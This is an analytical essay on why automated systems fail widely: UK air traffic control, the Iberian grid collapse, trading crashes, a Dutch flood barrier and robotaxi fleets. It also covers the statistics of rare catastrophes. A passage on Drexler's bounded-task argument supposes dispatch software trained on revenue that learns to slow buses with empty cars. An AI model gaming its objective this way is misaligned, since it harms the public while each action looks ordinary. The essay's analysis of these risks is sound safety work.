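San Francisco's traffic jam of 4 July 2026 built up over hours, where drivers and police could see it. On 28 April 2025, the power grid of mainland Spain and Portugal collapsed about half a minute after the first large group of generators disconnected. Both systems consist of many parts with narrow tasks, so narrow tasks alone can't explain why the grid failed so much faster and further.

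### Complex interaction and tight coupling

Charles Perrow's *Normal Accidents* (1984) explains such differences by how a system's parts interact and how tightly they are coupled. Interactions are *linear* if they follow a familiar order that operators can trace, and *complex* if parts affect one another in ways that nobody planned and operators can't readily see. A system is loosely coupled if it has enough slack for people to delay a step or find a substitute, and tightly coupled if each step sets off the next with little time or spare capacity in between.

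Perrow's main example was the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, where a relief valve stuck open in 1979 and let cooling water escape. A light on the control panel showed only whether the valve had been commanded to close, so the operators believed it had shut. Other readings misled them into cutting back the emergency cooling water, and part of the core melted. Perrow claimed that any system with both complex interactions and tight coupling will eventually have an accident in which small faults combine and spread. He called such accidents "normal" because they follow from the system's structure, not because they happen often.

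He also thought nobody could organise control of such a system well. Its complex interactions call for local control, because the people nearest a fault understand it best. Its tight coupling also calls for central control, because there is no time to consult. Robotaxi fleets have a mild form of this problem. In San Francisco's blackout of December 2025, firefighters could see which car was in their way, but they often had to telephone Waymo's staff to get it moved.

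A single automated car is both complex and tightly coupled in the second before a collision. City traffic is much more loosely coupled, because drivers can wait, turn off or travel later, and anyone can see a queue. Its coupling tightens at rush hour, when the roads have little spare capacity. A shared server tightens it further, because a server failure reaches every connected car without first passing through a queue. These placements are matters of judgement, since Perrow gave no method for measuring complexity or coupling. The sociologist Andrew Hopkins criticised this in 1999 as a serious weakness of the theory.

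The main reply came from researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, including Todd La Porte, Gene Rochlin and Karlene Roberts. They studied US aircraft carriers, US air traffic control and the electricity operations of PG&E, the utility whose substation fire later blacked out part of San Francisco. All three seemed complex and tightly coupled, yet serious accidents were rare. The researchers called them *high-reliability organizations* and credited constant training, open reporting of mistakes and overlapping checks by different people. Authority also shifted during emergencies. For example, even the most junior sailor on a carrier's deck could halt flight operations on noticing a danger. If an organization can switch between central and local control in this way, it can solve Perrow's problem.

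Scott Sagan compared the two theories in *The Limits of Safety* (1993), using the history of American nuclear weapons. No weapon had detonated by accident, which seemed to favour the Berkeley group, but Sagan found a long series of near misses and concluded that Perrow's theory fitted them better. Dulac, Marais and Leveson also objected that air traffic control is less tightly coupled than it looks, because controllers keep aircraft far enough apart to leave time to correct a mistake. On that reading, its good record shows the value of adding slack, which is consistent with Perrow's theory.

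### One flight plan and two identical computers

British air traffic control lost much of its spare capacity on 28 August 2023. NATS, the company that runs it, uses software to extract the British part of each flight plan and send it to controllers. One plan, for a flight from Los Angeles to Paris, stopped this processing for all flights, according to the *Independent Review of NATS (En Route) Plc's Flight Planning System Failure* (2024), which a panel wrote for the CAA, the UK's aviation regulator.

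The software found the point where the aircraft would enter British airspace and then searched for the point where it would leave. It rejected the two nearest candidates because they were not in the airline's original plan; a European system had added them later. The next candidate was DVL, the code for Deauville in France. The original plan contained DVL, but as the code for Devil's Lake in North Dakota. The software therefore placed the aircraft's exit from UK airspace long before its entry.

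The software treated this as corrupt data and disconnected itself to keep it from reaching the controllers, as its designers intended. The backup took over, received the same plan and disconnected too, about 20 seconds after the plan first arrived. The two computers were in separate rooms with separate power supplies but ran the same software on the same type of hardware.

That software had already processed more than 15 million plans without this problem, but any plan that stopped one copy was certain to stop the other. NATS had specified that the software must handle duplicate names, but the manufacturer, Frequentis Comsoft, missed the requirement when it wrote the code, and neither company's tests revealed the omission.

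Engineers then tried restarting the system, but the message system that supplied it kept the troublesome plan at the front of its queue until it received confirmation that the plan had been processed. Each time the restarted system reconnected, it received the same plan and shut down again. The panel found that both systems were working as designed, so this was an accident of interaction in Leveson's sense. The engineer on call took an hour and a half to reach the site. Nobody contacted the manufacturer for more than four hours, and its staff then found the solution in about 30 minutes.

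Controllers could keep working because their system stored flight data for the next four hours. But stored data goes out of date as aircraft change speed or route, and staff could enter only about 60 flight plans an hour by hand, compared with the usual 800. NATS limited traffic to 360 flights an hour from 11 a.m. and to 30 an hour from 1 p.m., and lifted the last restriction at 6:03 p.m. It used its manual capacity mainly for aircraft already in the air, because they couldn't stop, while most other flights could wait at an airport.

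The panel found no reports of safety incidents resulting directly from the failure, but the failure affected more than 700,000 passengers, about 300,000 of whom had their flights cancelled. Aircraft and crews ended the day in the wrong places, and some passengers did not get home until the end of the week. The panel put the total cost at £75 million to £100 million.

NATS estimated that it would need about 200 more staff to match 80% of the software's capacity by hand, and the panel accepted that the cost and the extra errors ruled this out. Keeping specialist engineers on site at all times to repair the software faster would cost another £11.5 million to £16.9 million a year, which would pay for itself only if it prevented a failure of this size every four to nine years. NATS had an earlier major failure in December 2014, almost nine years before the 2023 one, but faster repairs would only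 have shortened the 2023 failure, not prevented it. The panel recommended scheduling engineers on site according to demand, for example during the busy summer.

### Half a minute in Spain

The Iberian grid had no four-hour store to draw on. High voltage can damage equipment, so generators disconnect automatically when the voltage passes a set level. Many generators also hold the voltage down by absorbing reactive power, the part of an alternating current's power that flows back and forth without doing useful work. When one of these disconnects, it stops absorbing reactive power, and the voltage rises for the rest.

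All but the last of the times and amounts below come from the *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026), a briefing by ENTSO-E, the association of European grid operators. The last comes from the trade site Digital Substation.

| Time on 28 April 2025 | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:32:57 | Generators supplying 355 megawatts disconnect in Granada |
| 12:33:16 | Another 727 megawatts disconnect in Badajoz |
| 12:33:17 | Another 928 megawatts disconnect across five provinces |
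| 12:33:19 | The peninsula falls out of step with the rest of the continental grid |
| 12:33:21 | The alternating-current lines to France and Morocco disconnect |
| 12:33:29 | Spain and Portugal are in blackout |

The panel found several contributing causes. Spain allowed its 400-kilovolt lines to run at up to 435 kilovolts, compared with 420 in Portugal, which left Spanish generators little margin before they disconnected. Renewable plants mostly adjusted their reactive power to their own output instead of to the voltage. Some conventional power stations gave less help than the rules required. Small solar installations also disconnected, and local grid operators could not observe them in real time.

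Staff had large coils, called shunt reactors, that could have lowered the voltage, but they had to switch them on by hand. About 58% of the coils' capacity was in use at 12:32, and there was no time to connect the rest. The automatic defence also failed. It disconnects some customers when generation falls short, to rebalance supply and demand. This time the voltage was too high, and disconnecting customers doesn't fix that, because lightly loaded lines tend to raise the voltage further.

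The separation from France limited the damage. According to ENTSO-E's *28 April 2025 Blackout* (2026), a small area of south-west France had a brief disturbance and the rest of Europe had no significant disturbance. Dividing a robotaxi fleet among separate groups of servers follows the same principle, though the separated section of the grid covered two countries.

Digital Substation reports that restoration took 12 hours in Portugal and 16 in Spain. In other accounts, Spanish demand fully recovered at 11 a.m. the next day, more than 22 hours after the collapse. The 22-hour figure probably includes the last customers, while the 16-hour figure may refer to the main transmission grid.

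Officials reported eight deaths from the 2025 Iberian blackout, four of them caused by fires or carbon monoxide from makeshift heating, lighting and power. The full toll was probably higher. *Excess mortality attributable to the 2025 Iberian Peninsula blackout* (Konstantinoudis and Riou, 2026) compared deaths with the number expected without the blackout and estimated 167 extra deaths in Spain over three days, with a 95% interval from 28 to 300. It found no clear increase in Portugal. The increase in Spain was no longer clear over the full week, perhaps because some very frail people died only a few days earlier than they otherwise would have.

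*Exploring all-cause mortality surveillance during the Iberian Peninsula power outage* (García-García, León-Gómez and colleagues, 2025) had estimated 147 extra deaths in Spain, with an interval from −35 to 330. Because that interval includes zero, the data alone could not rule out that the blackout had no effect. The two estimates are close, but they describe the same deaths, so they do not confirm each other as studies of two different blackouts would.

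The North American blackout of 14 August 2003 affected about 50 million people, according to an abstract kept by NTIS, the US government's archive of technical reports. Some parts of the United States had no power for two days, and parts of Ontario had rolling blackouts for more than a week. New York City had about 90 excess deaths, according to a study cited in *Health Effects of Coastal Storms and Flooding in Urban Areas*.

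The official account is the U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *August 14th Blackout*. Shortly after 2:14 p.m., the alarm software at FirstEnergy, an Ohio utility, stopped working, and the operators didn't notice. The server that ran the alarms failed at 2:41. Its backup took over the stalled program and failed 13 minutes later. Between 3:05 and 3:41, three major power lines sagged into trees and disconnected. The final cascade began a few minutes after 4 p.m.

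Operators in Ohio had about an hour between the loss of the first of those lines and the cascade, far longer than operators in Spain had. But without alarms, the Ohio operators did not know they needed to act. The Task Force's four groups of causes were poor awareness of the grid's condition, poor understanding of the system, uncut trees and inadequate diagnostic support from regional coordinators.

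### A falling market and a five-second pause

Automatic trading can spread a disturbance through a market almost as quickly as a fault spreads through a power grid. On 6 May 2010, a large investor began selling 75,000 futures contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, on the S&P 500 share index. The two American market regulators, the CFTC and the SEC, described what followed in *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010*.

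The investor's program aimed to sell contracts equal to 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price. High-frequency traders, whose computers can buy and sell within fractions of a second, bought some of the contracts and soon began reselling them to one another. In one 14-second period they traded more than 27,000 contracts, but their combined holdings grew by only about 200. The program used trading volume to gauge how much the market could absorb, so this activity made it sell faster.

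Suppose that after the program sells a contract, traders resell it n times. Each sale by the program then produces n + 1 trades, and the program responds by selling 0.09 × (n + 1) more contracts. If n is 4, each sale leads to 0.45 more, and the effect dies out. If n is above about 10, each sale leads to more than one further sale, and the selling can continue until the program has sold everything. The same arithmetic applies when a stopped robotaxi causes further requests for help.

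The price of the futures fell by more than 5% in about four and a half minutes. An automatic safeguard at the exchange then paused trading for five seconds, and the price began to recover. Individual shares kept falling for longer because many firms' trading systems had also paused, each designed to keep its own firm from trading at prices that might be wrong. With those buyers gone, some shares sold for a penny. Most prices were close to normal again by about 3 p.m., less than half an hour after the selling program started, and the exchanges cancelled more than 20,000 of the most extreme trades.

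The regulators' account was incomplete. US prosecutors later charged Navinder Sarao, a trader in London, with helping to cause the fall by placing large orders that he meant to cancel. He pleaded guilty in 2016 to fraud and to placing such orders. Economists still disagree about how much he or the large investor contributed to the fall.

Knight Capital's failure on 1 August 2012 stayed mostly within one company. According to the SEC's order of October 2013, a technician installed new trading software on seven of Knight's eight servers and missed the eighth. A setting in the new software activated old, unused code on that server, which began sending orders without recognising that earlier ones had been filled. To fix the problem, staff removed the new software from the other seven servers, where it had been working correctly, and this activated the old code on those as well.

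Knight made more than 4 million trades in 45 minutes and lost over $460 million. The failure disturbed some share prices, but other firms did not run Knight's software, and the market as a whole kept working. Knight's staff intervened within minutes but made the failure worse because they had misidentified the cause. Disconnecting all eight servers would have limited the loss without requiring a diagnosis.

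### A barrier that has to close

The Maeslant barrier, near Rotterdam, has two floating gates, each about 210 metres long, that swing across a shipping channel to keep out the North Sea. Disconnecting the barrier during a storm can't make it safe. A computer called BOS decides when to close it and the smaller Hartel barrier nearby. CGI (2017), the company that maintains BOS, says the decision is "not in human hands" (translated from Dutch). The process follows a strict protocol, according to Computable's *Logica beheert ict Europoortkering tot 2028* (2011).

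Inaction is usually harmless for a traffic signal or a parked robotaxi, but if the barrier does nothing during a storm surge, the land behind it may flood. Closing it at the wrong time also causes problems, because it blocks ships and the Rhine's water builds up behind it. The original requirements allowed at most one failure to close in 1,000 attempts and one failure to reopen in 10,000.

*Achterlandstudie Maeslantkering* (Bijl, 2006), a study for the Dutch public works agency Rijkswaterstaat, reported that neither the Maeslant barrier nor the Hartel barrier met either requirement. An analysis estimated that, after improvements, the Maeslant barrier's chance of failing to close was no more than 1 in 100 for the coming storm season, while the Hartel barrier's was still 1 in 10. If a storm requires closure once every ten years, a failure rate of 1 in 100 means an average of one failure every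 1,000 years, and a rate of 1 in 1,000 means one every 10,000 years.

Dikes behind the barrier provide a second layer of protection. Bijl calculated that raising the chance of non-closure from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 would raise the water levels that the dikes must withstand by up to about 20 centimetres on the way to Rotterdam, and by less than 2 centimetres in much of the area. The calculation made the deliberately harsh assumption that the two barriers always fail together, instead of treating their failures as independent and multiplying two small probabilities. Rijkswaterstaat's *Systeemanalyse Rijn-Maasmonding* also examined whether changing the water level at which the barrier closes could make up for its lower reliability.

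Dutch rules for barriers of this kind take the dikes behind them into account. Rijkswaterstaat's *Evaluatie Voorliggende Keringen* (2026) gives the condition that engineers used to set a barrier's permitted annual chance of failure:

P(B) ≤ P_max / (10 × P(D | B))

Here P(B) is the chance that the barrier fails, P_max is the permitted chance of a flood behind the dikes, and P(D | B) is the chance that the dikes fail if the barrier has failed. Suppose the law permits one flood in 10,000 years. If the dikes would hold nine times out of ten after a barrier failure, the barrier may fail once in 10,000 years. If the dikes would certainly fail, the barrier may fail only once in 100,000 years. The factor of 10 limits the barrier's contribution to 10% of the permitted flood risk. Storm surge barriers also have a legal limit on the chance of non-closure each time they are needed.

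Engineers can't easily show that a barrier meets such a limit, because it seldom has to close. They would need about 3,000 closures in a row without a failure to be 95% confident that the failure rate was below 1 in 1,000, which would take 3,000 years at one test a year. They have to calculate the rate instead from the reliability of pumps, sensors, software and maintenance staff, so the result depends on whether they have thought of every way those can fail.

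According to a Rijkswaterstaat tender document, the control system containing most of the Maeslant barrier's automation will reach the end of its technical life in 2030, and a direct replacement is not possible. The agency wanted bidders to build a trial version of part of the system to show that they could achieve the failure probability they offered.

### Automation without machine learning

The flight-plan software, the generators' protective relays, Knight's servers and the flood barrier's computer all follow rules that people wrote, and nothing in the official accounts suggests that they use machine learning. The investor's selling program in 2010 also followed a fixed rule. Some high-frequency traders may have used statistical models fitted to past prices, but the regulators' explanation of the crash does not depend on this.

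Among the systems compared here, only robotaxis rely heavily on machine learning, though some traffic signals make limited use of it. Wide failures therefore don't require learned components. Replacing a robotaxi's neural networks with hand-written rules would not by itself prevent such failures, because a hand-written rule about a lost connection can stop a whole fleet as easily as a flaw in a neural network can.

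### Which premises separate the systems

The last column of the table covers only failures of the kinds described above. It leaves out deadlier air traffic control accidents involving two aircraft, because those were local in the same sense as road crashes.

| System | Safe state | What all units share | Speed of spread | Time for people to act | Worst recorded harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robotaxi fleets | Stopped, preferably out of traffic | Software, maps, servers, mobile network | Up to about an hour in Wuhan; an afternoon in San Francisco | Minutes to hours | One death, from a test car in Tempe; in wide failures, trapped passengers and a late ambulance |
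| Traffic signals | Flashing red | Power supply, central computer | Seconds for the signals, up to hours for the queues | Usually hours | Two days of jams across a county |
| Air traffic control | Fewer aircraft, with others held on the ground | Flight-plan software | 20 seconds to halt processing, hours to cut traffic | About two to four hours | Over 700,000 passengers affected |
| Power grids | Off, which protects equipment but not customers | Voltage and frequency | Seconds to minutes | Almost none in 2025, about an hour in 2003 | About 167 excess deaths in Spain |
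| Electronic markets | A pause in trading | Prices and exchanges | Seconds to minutes | Seconds to minutes | Over $460 million lost by one firm |
| Flood barriers | Closed in a storm, open afterwards | Control software, and the storm itself | Immediate if the barrier stays open, then as fast as the water rises | Hours, if the forecast is good | None at the Maeslant barrier; 1,836 deaths in the Dutch flood of 1953, before it existed |

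Every system in the table has components with narrow tasks, so narrowness doesn't distinguish local failures from wide ones. How much of the system a component can affect matters more. In Britain, a program that only had to find the British part of a flight's route caused restrictions on air traffic across the whole country. Containment doesn't distinguish local failures from wide ones either, because the precaution that kept bad data from reaching any British controller also stopped the service.

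A safe stop limits the harm to the unit that stops but can weaken damping in the wider system. The Spanish generators disconnected to avoid damage, and trading firms paused to protect their capital, which made conditions worse for those still operating. Robotaxis that halt in their lanes can do the same to the traffic behind them, including other robotaxis. The harm from a general stop depends on what people need from the system in the meantime. Investors can wait out a five-second trading pause, but a ten-hour power cut endangers patients on electric ventilators.

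The systems differ most in whether their parts fail independently and whether anything damps the effects of a failure. Knight's failure stayed mostly within one firm because its competitors ran different software. British air traffic control lost independence when both computers received the same flight plan, but their failure did not make computers elsewhere fail, and the four-hour store of flight data slowed the effect on traffic. Spain's grid lost both independence and damping, since every disconnection raised the voltage for the generators still connected. A grid's generators all share one electrical network, so giving each a different computer would not have removed that link.

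Vehicles on a road are not linked the way generators on a power grid are. A traffic queue takes minutes to grow by a few kilometres, while the Iberian grid collapse spread across Spain and Portugal in about half a minute. A robotaxi fleet that depends on a single server is closer to British air traffic control than to the Spanish grid. One fault can stop every car at once, but a stopped car in Wuhan does not stop another in Chongqing, and people usually have time to respond. They can also waste that time, as grid operators in Ohio did without working alarms and as Waymo did in the hours before its backlog in San Francisco.

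Grid engineers already have a partial remedy for safe stops that spread. They require large generators to *ride through* short disturbances, which means staying connected for a set time before disconnecting to protect themselves. Digital Substation recommends extending such rules to small solar installations. The rules expose each generator to slightly more wear or risk so that the grid doesn't lose hundreds of them at once. Letting a robotaxi drive for ten minutes to a parking place after it loses its connection would be a similar trade-off.

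## Whether such a system could fail catastrophically

No robotaxi fleet or traffic signal network has yet caused mass death or lasting damage to a city. A stronger version of the narrow-reach premise gives one reason to expect that none will. If every part of a system has a small, bounded task, the parts should be unable to pursue large-scale harm together.

### The argument from bounded tasks

K. Eric Drexler, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, sets out the reasoning behind this view in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019). He was writing about AI more capable than people, but he also mentions self-driving vehicles and describes their planning, perception and guidance as services to other components.

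Drexler's argument starts from what developers optimise a component to do. A car's planner might score paths by how safe and smooth they are over the next eight seconds. Optimisation focuses the planner on that task, and computing power spent on anything else is wasted. Goals such as avoiding shutdown or gathering resources are useful mainly to a system with open-ended aims for the distant future. They would not help a planner whose task ends in eight seconds, however capable it is. Combining many such components produces wider abilities, but Drexler argues that the combined system need not have a goal of its own. He also separates development from use, so that the software in service doesn't rewrite itself and engineers can test it thoroughly beforehand.

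A system made of bounded parts can still have long-term goals. A company may pursue growth for decades even though most of its people have limited jobs, and Drexler accepts that organisations and some advanced AI agents may develop such goals. A robotaxi fleet would come closer to this if its operator trained the dispatch software to maximise yearly revenue. The software might learn to send empty cars along bus routes, because slowing the buses brings the fleet more passengers. No car's planner would have that aim, and each trip would look ordinary.

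General models are also replacing narrow ones, as in end-to-end driving systems. Drexler answers that broad knowledge doesn't require a broad task. Translation, his example, improves with knowledge of history or chemistry but still only turns one text into another. The same argument applies to a network that outputs steering and acceleration. It would not apply to a general model that a company had told to run a city's fleet for a month, with authority to reroute cars and change their software. The argument holds only as long as developers keep the tasks bounded.

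More importantly for traffic, a system can cause large-scale harm without having that as a goal. The blackout of the Iberian peninsula happened even though no generator in Spain was designed to cause one. Drexler doesn't claim that bounded tasks remove this danger, and one of his chapters is called "The AI-services model brings ample risks". Bounded tasks make it less likely that a system will seek a catastrophe, but they don't prevent accidents or misuse. They also don't guarantee that a system's effects will be limited, since a whole fleet can share the same services.

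### Three routes to a much larger failure

| Route | Premises that fail together | Barriers that could remain |
|---|---|---|
| A bad software change in a moving fleet | Narrow reach, containment, safe stop, independence, possibly intervention | Release checks, staged installation, separate brakes, damping |
| A mass stoppage during a disaster | Safe stop, independence, damping, intervention | Early withdrawal, driving without a network, streets wide enough to pass |
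| A city that cannot move without the service | Narrow reach, independence, damping, possibly intervention | Rival operators, public transport, private cars |

A bad software change that only made cars halt would at worst repeat the Wuhan stoppage on a larger scale. To kill many people directly, a change would have to make cars drive dangerously, reach most of the fleet before the first crashes revealed the problem, and defeat the safeguards in each car.

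The harm would also depend on the size of the fleet. If 3,000 robotaxis were moving and one in 100 caused a death before it stopped, 30 people would die. At the same rate, 65,000 moving cars, which is 5% of the 1.3 million that receive Tesla's self-driving software, would cause 650 deaths, though most of those cars have a driver who could brake.

Waymo evaluates every new software and hardware configuration against acceptance criteria before release. These checks protect better against mistakes than against sabotage, because a saboteur could tamper with the software after the tests. Passengers can also intervene by using the "Pull Over" command in Waymo's cars or the stop button in Tesla's Cybercab, according to Engadget. But if these controls depend on the driving software, they could fail with it, and so could an operator's order to stop every car. A brake controller that remote updates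 cannot alter would be a stronger barrier. Crashes would mostly stay local, since a crash on one street doesn't cause another across town.

**Many robotaxis could stop at once during a disaster.** Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) warned that hundreds of stalled robotaxis could block emergency responders in an earthquake, flood or fire. Philip Koopman told Axios that San Francisco's blackout was "a preview of what will happen when there's an earthquake". The city's rail services also had to cut back that day, so in a disaster residents could lose several ways of leaving at once.

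Suppose 6,000 cars have to leave a hillside district on a road whose two outbound lanes carry 3,600 cars an hour. They would all be out in 100 minutes. If stopped robotaxis blocked one lane and only 1,500 cars an hour could get past, the evacuation would take four hours. If a fire reached the road after two hours, 3,000 cars would still be waiting to leave.

The chance of this combination depends on whether the disaster causes the stoppage. Suppose a severe earthquake strikes a city once in 100 years, and its robotaxi fleet stops for five hours once in 11 years. If the two were unrelated, they would coincide about once in two million years. But an earthquake can cut power and mobile service, and if half of severe earthquakes stopped the fleet, the two would coincide once in 200 years.

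An operator can withdraw its cars before a forecast storm, as Waymo did in November 2026, but it would have no such warning of an earthquake. In both cases, it would help if the cars could reach a parking place without a network connection. Koopman also recommends that Waymo hold mock disaster drills at its test facilities and invite city officials. Even in a very bad case, the earthquake or fire would probably cause most of the deaths, and the stopped cars would add to them by delaying ambulances and people trying to escape.

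A city's dependence on robotaxis could lead to catastrophe even without a crash. Suppose robotaxis carry most of the city's passengers, many households have sold their cars, and the city has cut its bus routes. A shutdown lasting months could then leave hospitals without enough staff and do lasting damage to the economy.

No city is close to this yet. In February 2026, Waymo provided 400,000 rides a week across all its markets, or about 57,000 a day, while residents of a single large metropolitan area make millions of trips a day. Wuhan managed without Baidu's robotaxis for four months because people had other ways to travel.

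In a city that depends on automated vehicles, suspending an unsafe fleet could cause the harm that officials wanted to prevent, so they might leave defective cars on the road. Rival companies could help only if they had spare cars. Suppose three companies each carry a quarter of a city's trips and have 80% of their cars in use at the busiest time. If one company shuts down, the other two can take over only half of its trips. The best protection is that dependence takes years to develop and is easy to measure, so a city can notice it in time to keep its buses running.

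### The crash record

Waymo reports 271.3 million driverless miles through June 2026. Compared with human drivers over the same distance, its cars had 82% fewer crashes that injured anyone and 95% fewer that caused a serious or fatal injury (about 3, compared with about 58 expected at the human rate).

Waymo compares its cars with human drivers of passenger vehicles in the same counties. It weights the human crash rate towards the districts where its own cars drive most, and adjusts the human injury rate because about 32% of injury crashes are never reported to police. The comparison excludes freeways, where Waymo has driven few miles, and combines all software versions.

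The method comes from peer-reviewed papers by Waymo researchers. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) summarises two of them, by Kusano and colleagues, which cover 7.1 million and 56.7 million miles. The second found that the largest reduction was in crashes between vehicles at intersections. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) describes a study of insurance claims, which the reinsurer Swiss Re carried out with Waymo. The study also compared Waymo's cars with newer human-driven cars that have modern driver assistance, and Waymo's advantage barely shrank.

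The main independent check comes from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS). In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) found 68% fewer crashes between 2021 and 2024, not roughly 65% fewer in 2025, as Engadget reported. They read the crash reports that companies had filed with NHTSA and judged which crashes a reasonable person would have reported to the police. According to IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), 22% of 736 crashes on public roads met that standard, including 64 with a driverless Waymo.

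| Study | Driverless miles | Comparison group | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kusano and colleagues, 2024 | 7.1 million | Human crash benchmarks | 80% in injury crashes, 55% in police-reported crashes |
| Swiss Re and Waymo | 25.3 million | All drivers; drivers of newer cars | 92% and 90% in injury claims |
| Teoh and colleagues, 2026 | About 50 million | Human drivers in the same four areas, over 222 billion miles | 68% in police-reportable crashes, 81% in injury crashes |
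| Waymo, to June 2026 | 271.3 million | Human drivers, weighted by district | 82% in injury crashes, 95% in serious ones |

The institute's result may understate Waymo's advantage. Human drivers leave around half of all crashes unreported, so a "reasonable person" standard probably counts some Waymo crashes that human drivers would not have reported. The institute found 76% fewer crashes in Phoenix, but only 35% fewer in San Francisco and 4% more in Austin, where the sample was small. Waymo's own figures show its largest reduction in injury crashes in San Francisco, at 90%. The two analyses count different crashes, and Waymo's weighting towards busy districts probably also widens the gap.

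Jacobs notes in *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* that the average human driver may be drunk, tired or distracted, so the comparison doesn't show how Waymo would fare against an attentive driver. Half of Waymo's crashes happened on streets with speed limits under 25 mph, compared with 8% of human drivers' crashes, and lower speeds usually mean milder injuries. Quartz (2026) reported calls for more independent evaluation, since much of the data comes from Waymo or its partners.

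Waymo also counts only crashes in which something touches its vehicle, so the comparison would omit a passenger who suffers whiplash when the car brakes for debris that isn't there. Engadget relayed a TechCrunch report that Waymo and Zoox cars injured dozens of test drivers in 2025, most often by braking suddenly.

One company's safety record doesn't apply to the others, most of which don't publish their mileage. *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (2024) compared early driverless operations in San Francisco and found that Waymo's cars crashed less often than human ride-hail drivers, while Cruise's crashed considerably more often.

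Deaths are too rare for a firm comparison between Waymo and human drivers. At the US average of a little over one death per 100 million miles, human drivers would cause about three deaths over Waymo's total distance. Waymo says it hasn't driven enough miles for a statistical test. At least one fatal crash has involved its cars. *Data* (2026), a Tucson news report, describes a motorcyclist who ran into the back of a Waymo in September 2025, fell into the road and died after another car hit him.

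### Why crash rates reveal little about rare events

A fleet can have an excellent crash record and still cause more deaths than it prevents. Suppose robotaxis drive 500 million miles a year and cause one death where human drivers would have caused six, saving five lives a year. Suppose also that, on average, a fleet-wide failure kills 1,000 people once every 100 years, or ten people a year. The first ten years have a 90% chance of passing without such a failure, in which case the fleet will appear to have saved 50 lives.

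More driving doesn't solve this problem, because miles are the wrong unit. A fleet that doubles in size collects evidence about ordinary crashes twice as fast, but it still goes through only one year of storms, blackouts and expired certificates per year. *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing* (2025) notes that calculations based on miles assume a constant failure rate and independence between miles, and that software updates or changing surroundings can break those assumptions. When a server that the vehicles share fails, their miles are not independent at all.

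Crash rates also leave out most of the harm from a stoppage. Waymo's count includes collisions with its stopped cars, but not delays, such as an ambulance arriving 40 minutes late. The Wuhan stoppage could have trapped ten times as many passengers without changing the injury rate.

### The rule of three

A better unit for fleet-wide failures is the city-year, or one city served for one year. If the chance of a catastrophe in a city-year is p, the chance of none in n independent city-years is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest value of p that a clean record still allows at 95% confidence, set that chance to 5%:

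(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Medical researchers use this "rule of three" when a trial finds no cases of a side effect. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* cautions that finding no cases doesn't prove that a treatment can't cause the side effect.

The Star's *Waymo is growing faster than ever. So are its glitches* (2026) reported that Waymo was operating in 15 US cities in August. If Waymo served those cities for one year without a catastrophe, the true rate could still be as high as 3/15, or one every five city-years. This approximation is slightly high for so few trials, and the exact limit is 18% a year per city instead of 20%. Even so, the clean record would be compatible with two or three catastrophes a year across the 15 cities. Nobody expects that many, but the evidence against it has to come from something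 other than the record. Lowering the limit to one in 1,000 city-years would take 200 years without a catastrophe in any of the 15 cities.

The calculation also assumes that the cities are independent, though they share software. *Absence of Fluoride Varnish–Related Adverse Events in Caries Prevention Trials* dealt with a similar problem, several treatments of the same children, by calculating the limit for three levels of correlation, from none to complete. For m cities with correlation ρ between them, a standard correction divides the number of city-years by 1 + (m − 1)ρ.

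| Correlation between the 15 cities | Equivalent independent city-years | Highest rate the clean record allows |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 15 | One in five years |
| 0.5 | 1.9 | 1.6 a year |
| 1 | 1 | 3 a year |

If a defect would affect every city at once, operating in 15 cities provides no more evidence about it than operating in one. The early years may provide even less evidence, because a fleet of 50 cars could not have blocked a city whatever went wrong.

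### Evidence that can tighten the limit

Near misses provide evidence sooner than catastrophes do. Suppose a city has a mass stoppage once every ten years, one in 100 stoppages happens during a disaster, and the remaining barriers fail in one in ten of those cases. A catastrophe would then occur once in 10,000 city-years. But an earthquake that stops the cars also blocks tow trucks and occupies firefighters. If the barriers therefore failed half the time, a catastrophe would occur once in 2,000 city-years. Better estimates depend on operators publishing the causes of their stoppages, which Baidu has not done for Wuhan.

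Engineers can also combine the operating record with evidence from a system's design. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) does this with conservative Bayesian inference, in which engineers start with the beliefs they can justify before the system enters service and make pessimistic assumptions about the rest.

Operating experience is good evidence against frequent failures, but confidence that rare ones won't happen has to come almost entirely from the design. As a simplified example, suppose design reviews justify 90% confidence that a certain fleet-wide failure is impossible, and the other 10% is the chance that it happens on average once every five city-years. After 15 independent city-years without the failure, that chance falls to about 0.6%. If the feared rate is instead once in 100 city-years, the same record lowers the chance only from 10% to 8.7%.

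Operators can expand in stages while they gather this evidence. In *Stochastic Modeling of Road Hazards on Intersections and their Effect on Safety*, Popov and colleagues cite an argument that such "confidence bootstrapping" is inevitable, and a method for limiting the risk at each stage. Expanding in stages is better suited to managing the risk of ordinary crashes than of mass stoppages, because if 100 cars stop together without causing trouble, that is little evidence of what would happen with 5,000.

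Deliberate tests can fill part of that gap. An operator can cut the network to some test cars, flood its help desk with simulated requests, or rehearse an evacuation with the fire service. An afternoon of such testing can provide evidence that might otherwise take decades to collect.

Splitting a fleet into separate groups also limits the size of the worst failure, even if nobody knows how often it would happen. If a group of 200 cars stopped across 1,000 kilometres of lanes, there would be 0.2 stopped cars per kilometre, far below the five per kilometre at which disruptive jams usually began in the Manhattan model. Inspectors could check the size of the groups and what they share before the service opened.
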